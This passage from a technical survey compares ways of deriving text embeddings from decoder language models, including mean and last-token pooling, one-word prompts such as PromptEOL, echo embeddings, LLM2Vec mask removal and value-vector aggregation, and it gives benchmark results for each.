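This difference also shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, as long as the states stay bounded. Ordinary prose doesn't consist of one repeated token, so the collapse is better as evidence of a limit on the architecture than as an explanation of low benchmark scores.

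*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) describes another way detail can get lost. A position can give an earlier token a low attention weight, but it can't remove the information about that token already contained in the states between them.

Attention weights are also unaffected by any component that all the keys share. If the same vector c is added to every key, each attention score q · kⱼ becomes q · kⱼ + q · c. The extra term is the same for every position, so the softmax cancels it. But if the values also share a component, the weighted sum passes it on in full, because the weights add up to 1. Lee and Clark argue that shared, redundant information therefore builds up from layer to layer while attention cannot respond to it.

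Both readouts contain such a component, because the weights in a mean also add up to 1. This does not harm comparisons within one text. But if the component is similar across texts, it pushes all cosine similarities towards 1. Lee and Clark's argument concerns tokens within a single text, so it does not establish how large this effect is.

### Does averaging reduce over-squashing?

Ding and colleagues extended the limit of Barbero and colleagues to the mean and concluded that averaging provably reduces over-squashing of early tokens. Their result for the last token is

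‖∂hₙ/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ K · Aₙᵢ

and for the mean-pooled vector v it is

‖∂v/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ (K/n) · (A₁ᵢ + A₂ᵢ + … + Aₙᵢ)

Here Aⱼᵢ is the share of token i in the state at position j, after all the layers have mixed the tokens through attention and residual connections. The shares in each state add up to 1. K is a constant that depends on the model's depth and its other components. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they change with the input.

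The limit for the last token depends on the single number Aₙᵢ, which can become very small. The limit for the mean adds up token i's shares in all n states. Ding and colleagues infer from this that the mean is less vulnerable to the loss of any one route.

Both results are only upper limits on sensitivity. If the limit is low, the sensitivity must be low, but the mean could have a higher limit than the last token and still be less sensitive. The limits are also very loose, because K is a product over all the layers. If each of 32 layers contributed a factor of only 2, K would be over four billion.

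The second problem is that averaging only redistributes a fixed total of these limits among the tokens. The last token's limits add up to K over all input tokens, because the shares Aₙ₁ to Aₙₙ add up to 1. The mean's limits also add up to K, because it averages n sets of shares that each add up to 1. In the four-token example with residual connections, averaging moved weight from the last token to the first. More generally, it shifts weight towards the beginning if, for every k, the combined share of the first k tokens never increases from one state to the next. The last state then gives those tokens their smallest share, so the average can't give them less. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* checked this condition on attention patterns averaged over many texts. About 0.4% of the comparisons violated it in models with RoPE, the most common positional encoding, and almost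 none did in models with the alternative ALiBi.

Ding and colleagues also consider the limiting case in which every state ends up containing only the first token. The two readouts are then the same vector, and both have a limit of zero for every other token, because none of the n states contains those tokens. Ding and colleagues present the zero limit as a weakness of the last-token readout, but it applies equally to the mean.

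A weaker version of the argument still holds. Each token is the most recent one for its own state, so recency bias favors it there. The mean includes all of these states and so spreads the benefit over the whole text, while the last-token readout gives it only to the end. This fits Springer and colleagues' random-token test and the retrieval scores, but it does not support the stronger claim that averaging preserves more information in total.

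### What any average discards

Even without a causal mask, averaging preserves the centre of a set of states but loses their spread. If one coordinate tracks how favourable a review is, a review with two passages that score +3 and −3 has the same mean as a bland one that scores 0 throughout.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this matters. For each pair of texts they computed two distances on a scale from 0 to 1: the distance d₁ between the means and the distance d₂ between the spreads of the states around those means. Their measure of the loss is

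(1 − d₁) · d₂

The loss is high only when the states of two texts have means that are close together and spreads that are different. Over nearly 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a model derived from BERT by contrastive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the loss in most of the models tested, apparently by drawing the states of each text closer together. The exception was a version of the small model MiniLM, where the loss rose from 0.242 to 0.313.

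These models use bidirectional attention, so the figures don't carry over directly to decoder-only models. In a decoder-only model, the states within one text also differ in how much of the text they are computed from, which could make the spread larger. The comparison still suggests that the mean loses more in a model that hasn't been trained for embeddings.

### Averaging over generated tokens

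The tokens a model generates in reply to a text come after it, so each of their states has access to the whole text. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared the two readouts on such tokens in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*.

Researchers gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, without the images, and instructed it to imagine how each scene would look. The model generated 128 tokens per caption, and the researchers took the final-layer states at those positions. As a reference, they used DINOv2, a vision model that turns each image into a vector. If the language model's vectors capture the scenes well, captions of similar-looking images should have similar vectors.

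To measure this, they made a table K of the similarities between all pairs of captions and a table L of the similarities between all pairs of images. After centring both tables, they computed

alignment = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result works like a correlation: 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern, and values near 0 mean that they are unrelated.

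The mean over the generated tokens reached 0.41. Max pooling reached 0.35, and attention pooling and the best single position each reached 0.29. The mean over the prompt's own tokens reached only 0.18, although the prompt contains the full caption. Averaging the prompt's tokens did no better than using the best single tokens near its end.

In another test, Wang and colleagues listed the ten images most similar to each caption's own image. They then ranked the other captions by how similar their vectors were to that caption's, and recorded the rank of the first one whose image was on the list. The median rank was 7 for the mean over generated tokens, 12 for the mean over the caption, 19 for the caption's last token and 39 for the last generated token.

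The last generated token did so badly partly because the researchers stopped each reply after 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. One sample reply ends with "Now", the first word of an unfinished sentence. The last state is then a prediction of the next word, much as in the random-token test. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because the mean also beat every other single position.

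Wang and colleagues next asked whether the gain comes from one good stretch of the reply or from combining several. They averaged the first, middle and final thirds separately and mixed the three vectors in 210 different proportions. Mixtures of all three did better than any third alone. Mixing also helped when the three vectors came from separate replies to the same caption, or from captions of three different parts of an image. The result also held for mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins, with correct solutions or protein structures in place of the images.

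Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens carry complementary information. A simpler explanation is that each token's state contains the same content plus noise from the particular word it has to predict, and that averaging cancels the noise. They argue against this with a control that paired the captions with the wrong images, where the benefit of averaging disappeared. The control shows that averaging can't create a match where there is none, but the noise explanation predicts the same result, because with the wrong images there is no shared content for averaging to bring out. The mixtures of different image parts are better evidence of complementary information, since those captions describe different things.

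The quality of the average also depends on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues had a weaker model, OLMo3-7B, write replies and ran them through Qwen3-14B. The alignment first rose as they averaged more tokens and then fell, whereas with Qwen3's own replies it kept rising. They suspect that factual errors in OLMo3's replies caused the fall. Given a caption about Dublin's Poolbeg power station, for example, OLMo3 placed the station in Canada. The method is also slow because it needs a further step for each of the 128 generated tokens, while a readout of the prompt needs only one pass through the model.

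## Can a prompt make the final token summarise the text?

The last state of an ordinary language model makes a poor embedding because the model uses it to predict the next word, which often has little to do with what the text means. A prompt can change which word comes next by asking for a one-word summary. A good prediction of the next word is then itself a summary, so the last state has to contain what the model needs to choose one.

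Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, named this method PromptEOL, where EOL stands for "explicit one-word limitation". The user inserts the text into the template

This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:"

and runs the model once without generating anything. The embedding is the hidden state at the final quotation mark, which is the state that would produce the summary word. For "A jockey riding a horse", the vocabulary word whose vector best matches this state is "Equestrian". The embedding is still the whole state, with thousands of numbers, so two sentences can share a best word and have different embeddings.

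### Why the template has this form

The idea came from BERT, which learns to fill in blanks. An earlier method used the template *This sentence: "[text]" means*, followed by a blank and a full stop, and took BERT's state at the blank. Jiang and colleagues tested the template without the full stop on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The Spearman correlation, which compares the pairs' ranking by cosine similarity with their ranking by human rating, fell from 73.44 to 33.89 (multiplied by 100).

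Jiang and colleagues concluded that the full stop leaves room for only one word, forcing BERT to condense the sentence. A decoder-only model cannot attend to a full stop after the position it is predicting, so the template has to state the limit in words. Without "in one word", the model tends to begin a longer explanation. The best match for the jockey sentence is then a word like "The", which could begin an explanation of almost any sentence. The colon and the opening quotation mark make a punctuation mark unlikely as the next token.

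The BERT result has a better explanation than the one-word limit. Zhang, Chang and Li (2024), in *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models*, repeated the test with other endings. BERT scored 27.21 with nothing after the blank, 73.61 with a full stop, 75.32 with a question mark and 77.59 with an exclamation mark. Three blanks before the full stop leave room for a longer answer, but they raised the score only slightly, to 74.50. Perhaps BERT has learned that texts end in punctuation, and so fills a blank at the end with a full stop whatever the sentence means. The state would then contain a prediction that is useless for comparing sentences, just as "The" is in a decoder.

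Zhang, Chang and Li found that decoders scored clearly higher with the original template. Across seven sentence-similarity datasets, Mistral-7B averaged 73.32 with it and 61.91 with *This sentence: "[text]" can be summarized as*, while LLaMA-2 7B averaged 70.03 and 46.61. The second template lacks the final colon and quotation mark as well as "in one word", so the test doesn't show how much of the difference is due to that phrase.

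The template also makes every input end in the same tokens, which removes the problem that Springer and colleagues exposed by adding random final tokens. It also puts several words after the text, so the model has several positions with access to the whole text instead of one, and the last state can draw on what the model computed at those positions.

### Model size and the choice of layer

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The similarity columns below show averages over the same seven datasets. For the classification column, they trained small classifiers on the embeddings for seven tasks, such as judging film reviews, and averaged the accuracies.

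| OPT model | Similarity | Similarity, with an example in the prompt | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 67.00 | 67.46 | – |
| 350M | 65.03 | 69.02 | – |
| 1.3B | 73.18 | 77.52 | 89.87 |
| 2.7B | 69.30 | 78.18 | 90.77 |
| 6.7B | 72.10 | 79.08 | 91.34 |
| 13B | 71.86 | 79.04 | 91.17 |
| 30B | 72.43 | 78.94 | 91.25 |
| 66B | 68.84 | 78.19 | 91.45 |

The largest model did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model on similarity tasks but did best on classification. Larger models' states apparently contain at least as much useful information as smaller models' states, but cosine similarity captures less of it than a trained classifier does.

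The example in the third column is a sentence with its one-word summary, placed before the template. The best example for the 2.7B model, the jockey sentence with "Equestrian", raised the average by almost nine points. Jiang and colleagues chose it from 300 candidates by testing each on rated sentence pairs, so these scores are not strictly zero-shot. About 98% of the candidates helped the 2.7B model, but only one helped the smallest model.

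Part of the trouble with large models comes from reading the last layer. *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared three sizes of LLaMA-2, using a method that averages the embeddings from several one-word prompts. At the last layer, the 7B and 70B models scored almost the same, 75.35 and 75.41. At a layer about a tenth of the way down from the top, their scores rose to 77.00 and 78.06. The 13B model reached only 76.08, so even then scores did not rise steadily with size.

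A better layer can help as much as a better prompt. With the original template, LLaMA-2 7B scores 70.03 at the last of its 32 layers and, according to *ReverseEOL*, 74.88 at layer 27. In all three models for which that paper compares layers, the last layer did worse than somewhat earlier ones, and the second-to-last was the best or close to it. This fits the last layer's narrow role in predicting the next token. Larger models don't always do better, even at the second-to-last layer, where the 3B model did best among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

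### Does the last token now beat the mean?

On the MTEB subset of Springer and colleagues, a one-word prompt raised Mistral-7B's last-token average from 32.52 to 54.96. This is also well above the 45.88 of the plain mean, and almost equal to the 55.07 of echo embeddings, which repeat the input. The prompt beat the plain mean on every type of task except retrieval:

| Task | Plain mean | Last token with one-word prompt |
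|---|---|---|
| Classification | 58.21 | 66.01 |
| Pair classification | 73.87 | 81.82 |
| Reranking | 54.44 | 66.24 |
| Sentence similarity | 56.97 | 70.13 |
| Clustering | 23.85 | 26.48 |
| Retrieval | 20.35 | 19.13 |

The last token's retrieval score was only 2.60 without the prompt, so the prompt helped greatly there too, but the score was still lower than with mean pooling.

Averaging does not benefit in the same way. *ReverseEOL* gives results for all three standard readouts with the PromptEOL template and LLaMA-2 7B:

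| Readout | Sentence similarity | 32 MTEB datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 74.88 | 44.57 |
| Position-weighted mean | 57.82 | 42.30 |
| Mean | 51.51 | 40.82 |

The template improves the state at the final quotation mark, but averaging mixes that state with the states of the text's own tokens, which the words after the text cannot change. Pair classification was the exception, where the mean scored 66.19 and the last token scored 62.36.

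### Sensitivity to wording

Springer and colleagues sampled twelve wordings instead of using the exact PromptEOL template, and picked the one that scored best on a retrieval dataset. The 54.96 is therefore the score of a selected wording. The twelve used verbs such as "summarize" and "categorize", and varied in punctuation and capital letters. Scores varied much more between them than between wordings of the plain or repeated input. Several end in a full stop or an exclamation mark, after which a summary word is not the obvious next token. This may explain some of the variation.

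Similar prompts can also produce very different scores. *ReverseEOL* includes two more templates that request one word and end in a colon and a quotation mark. On sentence similarity, Mistral-7B scored 75.43 with *Summarize sentence: "[text]" in one word:"* and 59.60 with *The representative word for sentence: "[text]" is:"*. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was only about five points, so a wording that fails in one model may be tolerable in another.

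Averaging embeddings over paraphrases of a prompt can make results worse. Lei and colleagues wrote seven paraphrases of the PromptEOL template and averaged their embeddings with the original's, which lowered LLaMA-2 7B's score from 70.03 to 62.72. Small changes inside a longer prompt had less effect. When they replaced 10% of the words in a sentiment prompt with synonyms, many of them unnatural, scores had a standard deviation of only 0.67 across versions. Users can't tell from a prompt's meaning how well it will work, so it is worth testing several prompts on labelled data.

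### Prompts for several aspects of a text

A single word may not cover everything that matters about a text. Lei and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "smart and alert" and "a small gem". Even with PromptEOL's request for one word, the most likely next tokens in Mistral-7B included "I", "one", "a" and "the", which have almost no content.

Their method, MetaEOL, uses eight prompts instead. GPT-4 wrote two for each of four tasks: classifying the topic, judging the sentiment, paraphrasing and extracting facts. Each prompt contains a description of its task, followed by a request for one word. For the same review, the topic prompt made "Culture" likely, the sentiment prompt "positive", the paraphrase prompt "intelligent" and "clever", and the fact prompt "conversation" and "gem". The final embedding is the average of the eight last-token states.

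MetaEOL raised LLaMA-2 7B from 70.03 to 75.96 on sentence similarity. The gain came from the variety of tasks, since eight versions of one request lowered the score. The sentiment prompts alone scored 67.06, below PromptEOL, yet adding them to the topic prompts raised the score from 70.92 to 71.48. The method takes eight passes through the model for each text, which is easier to accept for a stored document collection than for queries that arrive one at a time.

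If the user knows which aspect matters, one suitable prompt may be enough. Lei and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of the seven classification tasks, except that the two film-review tasks shared one. These prompts averaged 91.76 on their own tasks, compared with 91.81 for MetaEOL and 90.94 for PromptEOL. The tasks all use single sentences, so the results don't show how well eight prompts cover a long document with several unrelated topics.

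### Hints before the request

Zhang, Chang and Li tried to improve the single prompt by adding a fixed beginning. One version starts with "After thinking step by step", although the model produces no reasoning before the state is read out. They call this a pretended chain of thought. The other begins with an explanation that subjects and actions usually carry the essence of a sentence and that descriptive words matter less.

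With LLaMA-2 7B, the average on sentence similarity rose from 70.03 to 76.86 with the pretended reasoning and to 77.14 with the explanation. But Zhang, Chang and Li read these two prompts at the second-to-last layer and PromptEOL at the last. Their own results on STS-B separate the two changes:

| Prompt | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEOL | 71.66 | 76.30 |
| Pretended reasoning | 72.73 | 78.95 |
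| Explanation of what matters | 77.15 | 80.34 |

Taking the PromptEOL embedding from one layer lower raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding the pretended reasoning at that layer raised it by another 2.7. The explanation helped more than the pretended reasoning, but it is less reliable in small models. It lowered the 2.7B OPT model's score from 69.30 to 63.83 and raised the 13B model's from 71.86 to 75.58. Its longer wording may be harder for small models to use.

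### Reading the text in reverse as well

Even with a prompt, the last token's state draws on words that the model processed without access to the words that followed. *ReverseEOL* adds a second pass with the words in reverse order. For "The little dog is chasing a cat", the second input is "cat a chasing is dog little The", in a template that describes the sentence as reversed. In this pass, the state at "is" draws on "cat a chasing" instead of "The little dog". The final embedding is the average of the last-token states from the two passes.

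For LLaMA-2 7B with the PromptEOL template, this raised the sentence similarity score from 74.88 to 78.69 and the average over 32 MTEB datasets from 44.57 to 49.91, but it takes 1.96 times as long. The reversed text alone scored only 71.30 on sentence similarity, so the benefit comes from the combination. Averaging two different prompts for the text in its normal order doesn't have the same effect. PromptEOL combined with pretended reasoning scored 76.79, less than pretended reasoning alone.

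Shuffling the words in the second pass also helps. The combined score was then 76.74 on sentence similarity and 48.21 on MTEB. Shuffling achieved about half of the gain from reversal on sentence similarity and two thirds on MTEB. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving each word different predecessors. Reversal helps more, perhaps because it keeps words that belong together close to each other.

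### Long texts

One-word prompts are weakest at retrieval, which also has the longest texts. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ArguAna, which has long queries, LLaMA-2 7B scored 11.65 with PromptEOL, 14.24 with the plain last token and 33.59 with the plain position-weighted mean. On SciFact, where the task is to find scientific abstracts that bear on a claim, the position-weighted mean scored 38.89 and PromptEOL 27.16. PromptEOL did better on NFCorpus, a set of medical searches, scoring 13.59 against 6.13 for the position-weighted mean.

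Length is probably only part of the reason. Search requires telling apart many documents on the same subject, and a hidden state that predicts one summary word may capture the subject better than the details. The model might predict the drug's name for two articles about the same drug, even if only one answers the query.

The reversed pass raised LLaMA-2 7B's retrieval score from 26.92 to 34.15, a larger gain than its average gain over all the MTEB datasets. *ReverseEOL* takes this as a sign that reversal helps with long inputs, but all its tests cut texts off at 512 tokens. The results are therefore little evidence of whether reversal helps with reports or transcripts of several thousand tokens, on which the plain mean still worked.

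### Attention values instead of hidden states

A prompt changes what the last token's hidden state predicts. Another option is to read a different vector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the value vectors from the attention step because they expect hidden states to reflect the next word more than the overall meaning of the text.

They theorise that a text's meaning shows in the whole range of continuations it makes likely, not just in the next word. Because a text influences its continuation through its tokens' value vectors, these should carry more of the meaning than hidden states do. To test this, they split long documents in two and tried to match each first part with its second part. In the deeper layers, matching worked better with averaged value vectors than with averaged hidden states.

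The basic method, value aggregation, needs no prompt. It averages the values over all n tokens and over a chosen set S of layers:

v = (1/|S|) Σ (1/n) (v₁ + … + vₙ), with the outer sum over the layers in S

This is a mean-pooled readout of a different vector. A second version returns to the last token. It weights each value by the attention that the final position pays to it, and multiplies the sum by the layer's output matrix W:

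a = W · (αₙ₁v₁ + … + αₙₙvₙ)

The result is what the attention step adds to the last token's hidden state in that layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this version aligned because W maps the values into the same space as the hidden states. The aligned version needs a prompt for the same reason the last hidden state does. They tried it with the PromptEOL template and with FutureEOL, an instruction to forecast the following tokens in one word. The table gives averages over 14 tasks.

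| Method | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, plain | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Position-weighted mean, plain | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| PromptEOL | 43.55 | 41.77 |
| MetaEOL | 50.83 | 52.72 |
| Value aggregation, no prompt | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| Aligned version, PromptEOL template | 52.51 | 56.83 |
| Aligned version, FutureEOL template | 54.98 | 56.84 |

Without any prompt, averaged values roughly match MetaEOL with about an eighth of the compute. They do best on tasks where one-word prompts do poorly. On ArguAna, LLaMA-2 scored 45.76 with averaged values, about four times its PromptEOL score. On STS-B, PromptEOL scored 75.32 and averaged values scored 63.03.

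It is less clear that the improvement comes from the values themselves. The aligned version combines several layers chosen with the help of labelled data, while standard PromptEOL uses only the last layer, and switching to a single lower layer can add several points. The comparison between averaged values and averaged hidden states may also be unfair. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues averaged LLaMA-2's hidden states over tokens and selected layers, the result scored 0.26 on SciFact, although the position-weighted mean of the last layer had scored 38.89. This gap suggests that a few very large states dominated the average. Large states are less likely to dominate averaged values, because the model normalises each hidden state before computing the value. Averaging normalised hidden states from the same layers would therefore be a fairer test.

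The advantage persisted after training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B contrastively on about a million examples, once with averaged value vectors and once with averaged last-layer hidden states. Value vectors did better by 3.8 points on reranking and 2.0 on sentence similarity, but slightly worse on clustering and classification. Training only the model's attention parts gave nearly the same results with less than a quarter of the trainable parameters.

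### Matching medical questions with answers

One-word prompts can also be used to produce a frozen model's states as input for a small trained network. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) applies this method to questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The question template includes the phrase "is answered in one word", and the option template is a request for the option's meaning in one word. The language model processes the question and each option separately. Two small networks, one for questions and one for options, then map the last-token states into a shared space, and the system picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to the question.

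The question template prompts the model for an answer instead of a summary. The last state's focus on the next word then helps, because that word should be the answer or something close to it. Even without the trained networks, prompted states from Qwen3-8B gave the right option 34.0% of the time, compared with 25.0% for guessing.

With plain last-token states and trained networks, two smaller models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite-4.2-3B, got about 33% of the test questions right. With prompts and better training settings, they reached 41.7% and 42.5%, and Qwen3-8B reached 46.0%. To isolate the prompt's effect, Mantha kept the layer and training settings the same and tested Granite on separate validation questions. The prompt raised accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1%. A simple "Question: … Answer:" format reached 47.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on asking for one word.

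However, those settings were poor for plain states. Lowering the learning rate alone raised their accuracy to 45.3%, and Mantha tested the one-word prompt at that rate only with more layers added. The prompt's effect under good settings therefore remains uncertain. The choice of layer also mattered. With the one-word prompt, the state from the middle layer alone did no better than guessing, though only at the higher learning rate.

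Questions with words such as "except" or "not" were much harder. Qwen3-8B got 34.9% of them right, compared with 48.7% of the others. Mantha suggests, but did not test, that the embedding of such a question lies close to its topic, so a true statement about the topic looks like the best match even when the question asks for the false one.

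## Does averaging work better once early tokens can see later ones?

A one-word prompt improves the state at the end of the prompt, but it cannot give the text's early states information about later tokens, so a mean over the text still includes many states with little context. Methods that do give early states this information can help test whether the mean does poorly because averaging is a bad way to combine states or because the states lack context.

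### Echo embeddings

Springer and colleagues leave the model and its mask alone and change the input. Their prompt contains the text twice:

*Rewrite the following sentence: [text] The rewritten sentence: [text]*

An echo embedding is the average of the model's states over the second copy of a text that appears twice in the prompt. If the text is "The film was not good", the state at the second "film" can draw on "not good", because those words have already occurred in the first copy. The prompt asks the model to rewrite the text, which is meant to encourage it to use the first copy, but asking it to repeat the text works about as well.

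Springer and colleagues tested whether later information reaches early positions by taking sentences with identical first halves and averaging only the states of that half. In a single copy of the input, these averages would be the same for every sentence. In the second copy they differed, and the query was typically closer to the sentence that matched its full meaning. Echo embeddings also did well on the triples whose difference comes late, and adding a random token at the end reduced their performance only a little.

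On the MTEB subset, repetition raised the mean's score for all three models:

| Model | Plain mean | Echo mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.88 | 55.07 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 44.65 | 50.26 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 45.15 | 55.60 |

Mistral-7B gained most on sentence similarity, where its score rose from 56.97 to 72.40. LLaMA-2 7B got worse on two task types, falling from 18.63 to 16.12 on retrieval and from 68.46 to 66.29 on pair classification, although Springer and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across task types and models.

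### What the second copy adds

A longer prompt could help for reasons unrelated to later context, so Ding and colleagues tested the role of that context by blocking attention between the two copies of the input. On four sentence-similarity tasks, echo embeddings had an average score of 68.00, which fell to 54.25 when the second copy could not attend to the first. As a control, they blocked attention from the first copy to the second, and the score was 67.89. This control is not very informative because the causal mask already blocks that attention.

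The masking test shows that the second copy depends on attention to the first, but not what information that attention provides. It may give the model a fuller understanding of each word in context, or it may just let the model copy. In the second copy, the model can predict almost every next token by looking it up in the first, and the mean-pooled vector corresponds roughly to the average of the model's predictions. The echo embedding might then be close to a list of the words in the text, which is useful for comparing texts. Blocking attention to the first copy would remove both benefits, so the test can't distinguish between them.

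The test with shared first halves is some evidence that copying isn't the whole explanation. If the states were only copying, most of those in the shared half would predict words from that half, which are the same in every sentence.

### Costs and failures of repetition

Repetition doubles the length of the text, and the number of query–key pairs in attention grows with the square of the length. The extra time therefore depends on how long the texts are. Fu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Token Prepending*, measured 1.67 times the usual running time on short sentences. Ding and colleagues measured 3.45 times the usual running time and four times the memory on retrieval tasks with Mistral-7B.

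The gains are also less reliable in retrieval. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, echo embeddings beat the plain mean in 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. All six losses were on ArguAna and SciFact, where repetition lowered every model's score. Mistral-7B's score on SciFact fell from 42.10 to 28.93.

Echo embeddings did worse than the plain mean on long documents. With inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, Mistral-7B averaged 26.4 over the four long-text tasks with the plain mean and 23.8 with echo embeddings. Gemma2-9B averaged 34.5 and 15.4. Length alone doesn't explain Gemma's losses, because its echo embeddings also did worse on all four tasks when Ding and colleagues cut the inputs off at 512 tokens.

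### Removing the mask

The alternative to repeating the text is to let all its tokens attend to each other. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, do this in three steps:

1. They remove the causal mask, so that the model has bidirectional attention.
2. They train the model to fill in hidden tokens, which they call masked next-token prediction.
3. They train it contrastively on single sentences, without any labelled pairs.

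The filling-in step teaches the model to use later tokens. BehnamGhader and colleagues replace some of the tokens in Wikipedia text with underscores. In "The film was _ good", for example, the model might have to predict "not". It does this from the state at "was", one position before the gap, as in ordinary next-token prediction, but that state can now include information from "good".

The contrastive step runs each sentence through the model twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so each sentence gets two slightly different embeddings. Training treats these two as a matching pair and the other sentences in the batch as non-matches. This method, called SimCSE, comes from earlier work on BERT.

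Both training steps are short. For a model with seven or eight billion parameters, the filling-in step takes about 100 minutes on one GPU and the contrastive step about three hours. BehnamGhader and colleagues train small added matrices instead of all the weights, and they use Wikipedia because it was presumably in the models' pretraining data. The training should therefore add little new knowledge.

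The table gives averages over all 56 English MTEB datasets. The column for the unchanged models shows the position-weighted mean, which was the best causal readout, and the next three columns show the plain mean.

| Model | Causal | Mask removed | Plus filling in | Plus contrastive step | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.05 | – | 41.43 | 49.42 | 39.10 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 44.54 | – | 45.70 | 55.36 | 45.36 |
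| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 46.86 | 49.43 | 56.80 | 50.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 30.56 | 48.84 | 56.23 | 45.32 |

The benefit of later context varies greatly between models. Echo embeddings beat the best causal readout by 7.8 points for Mistral-7B but by only 0.8 for LLaMA-2 7B and 1.3 for Llama-3-8B. Springer and colleagues found a larger gain for LLaMA-2 7B, but they used the plain mean as their baseline and tested on a different set of tasks. The position-weighted mean makes up for some of the missing context without extra computation.

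After the filling-in step, the models roughly match or beat echo embeddings and need only one copy of the text. Running all of MTEB took about 44 hours with the converted Mistral-7B and 64 hours with echo embeddings, on the same eight GPUs.

### Why removing the mask can help or harm

Without further training, removing the causal mask raised Mistral-7B's score by 4.4 points and lowered Llama-3-8B's by 13.4. It also lowered the best scores of the other two models on a subset of 15 tasks, from 34.99 to 30.26 for Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and from 47.85 to 38.22 for LLaMA-2 7B. Fu and colleagues, using a one-word prompt and the last token, also found a substantial drop when they allowed bidirectional attention within the text in LLaMA-2 7B.

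Removing the mask does harm because the model learned its weights during pretraining for states computed only from earlier tokens. Without the mask, each attention step also mixes in later tokens, so every layer receives inputs unlike those in training.

To find out why Mistral-7B is different, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask and compared the two versions of each state by cosine similarity. The similarity was low at almost all layers and positions for Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and LLaMA-2 7B, but very high throughout for Mistral-7B. They found the same pattern with other paragraphs and other versions of Mistral-7B.

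BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers used some form of bidirectional attention in pretraining, possibly prefix language modelling, in which the tokens in the opening part of a text can all attend to each other and the model predicts the rest. This would explain why the model tolerates bidirectional attention, but they had no information about its training to confirm it. High cosine similarity is also weak evidence that two states carry the same information, because a few large components can dominate the measure. The states here must have changed in some useful way, since the embeddings improved.

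Mistral-7B is thus an unusual model to generalise from, yet *Causal2Vec* points out that most embedding methods with bidirectional attention are built on it.

### The shared-prefix test

BehnamGhader and colleagues also checked whether their models use the later tokens. They took 35 triples written for the echo experiments, each containing a query, a right match and a wrong match that all begin with the same words. In one triple, the shared opening is "She loves to travel in summer". The query continues with a preference for cold places over hot, crowded ones, the right match with "specifically to chilly locations", and the wrong match with a preference for "hot and bustling tourist spots".

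The embedding was the mean over the shared opening alone, so any preference for the right match must come from later tokens.

For Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, removing the causal mask and training the model to predict hidden tokens was enough to separate right matches clearly from wrong ones. LLaMA-2 7B showed the same trend. For Mistral-7B, the right match was closer even without training, which is consistent with its benchmark scores. The test shows that later information reaches the early states. Because it uses a small set of simple sentences, it doesn't show how much of that information the early states of a long document would contain.

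### The best readout changes with the mask

BehnamGhader and colleagues compared three readouts at every stage on their 15-task subset. "End" is the state at the end-of-sequence token, and "weighted" is the position-weighted mean.

| Stage | LLaMA-2: end | Mean | Weighted | Mistral: end | Mean | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 33.23 | 45.83 | 47.85 | 22.12 | 43.00 | 44.01 |
| Mask removed | 34.47 | 38.22 | 37.50 | 25.17 | 50.07 | 45.20 |
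| Mask removed, filling in | 32.66 | 48.00 | 44.30 | 26.54 | 53.89 | 48.93 |
| Causal, contrastive step | 38.47 | 52.03 | 53.55 | 34.60 | 52.04 | 53.95 |
| All three steps | 50.61 | 58.97 | 55.75 | 53.67 | 60.50 | 57.55 |

With the causal mask, the weighted mean beats the plain mean, both before and after contrastive training. Without the mask, the plain mean is better at every stage. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B shows the same pattern, although the two means are practically tied when the mask is removed without training.

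This is what one would expect if early states are less useful because they lack context. Giving late states extra weight helps as long as they draw on more of the text than early ones. Once all states draw on the whole text, the extra weight loses this advantage and probably does harm, because each state still reflects its own part of the text most strongly. An even average then covers the text better.

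The end token still scores below both means after all three steps. This comparison may favour the mean, since the contrastive step in LLM2Vec uses mean pooling. But the filling-in step uses no readout, and after it the mean leads by 15 points for LLaMA-2 7B and by 27 for Mistral-7B. Giving every position access to the whole text evidently doesn't turn the end token's state into a summary of it.

### Passing a summary to the front

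A model can also keep its mask if early positions receive a summary of the whole text. Fu and colleagues do this by inserting a placeholder token before the text. After each of the first few layers, they overwrite the placeholder's state with the state at the final position:

hₚ ← hₙ

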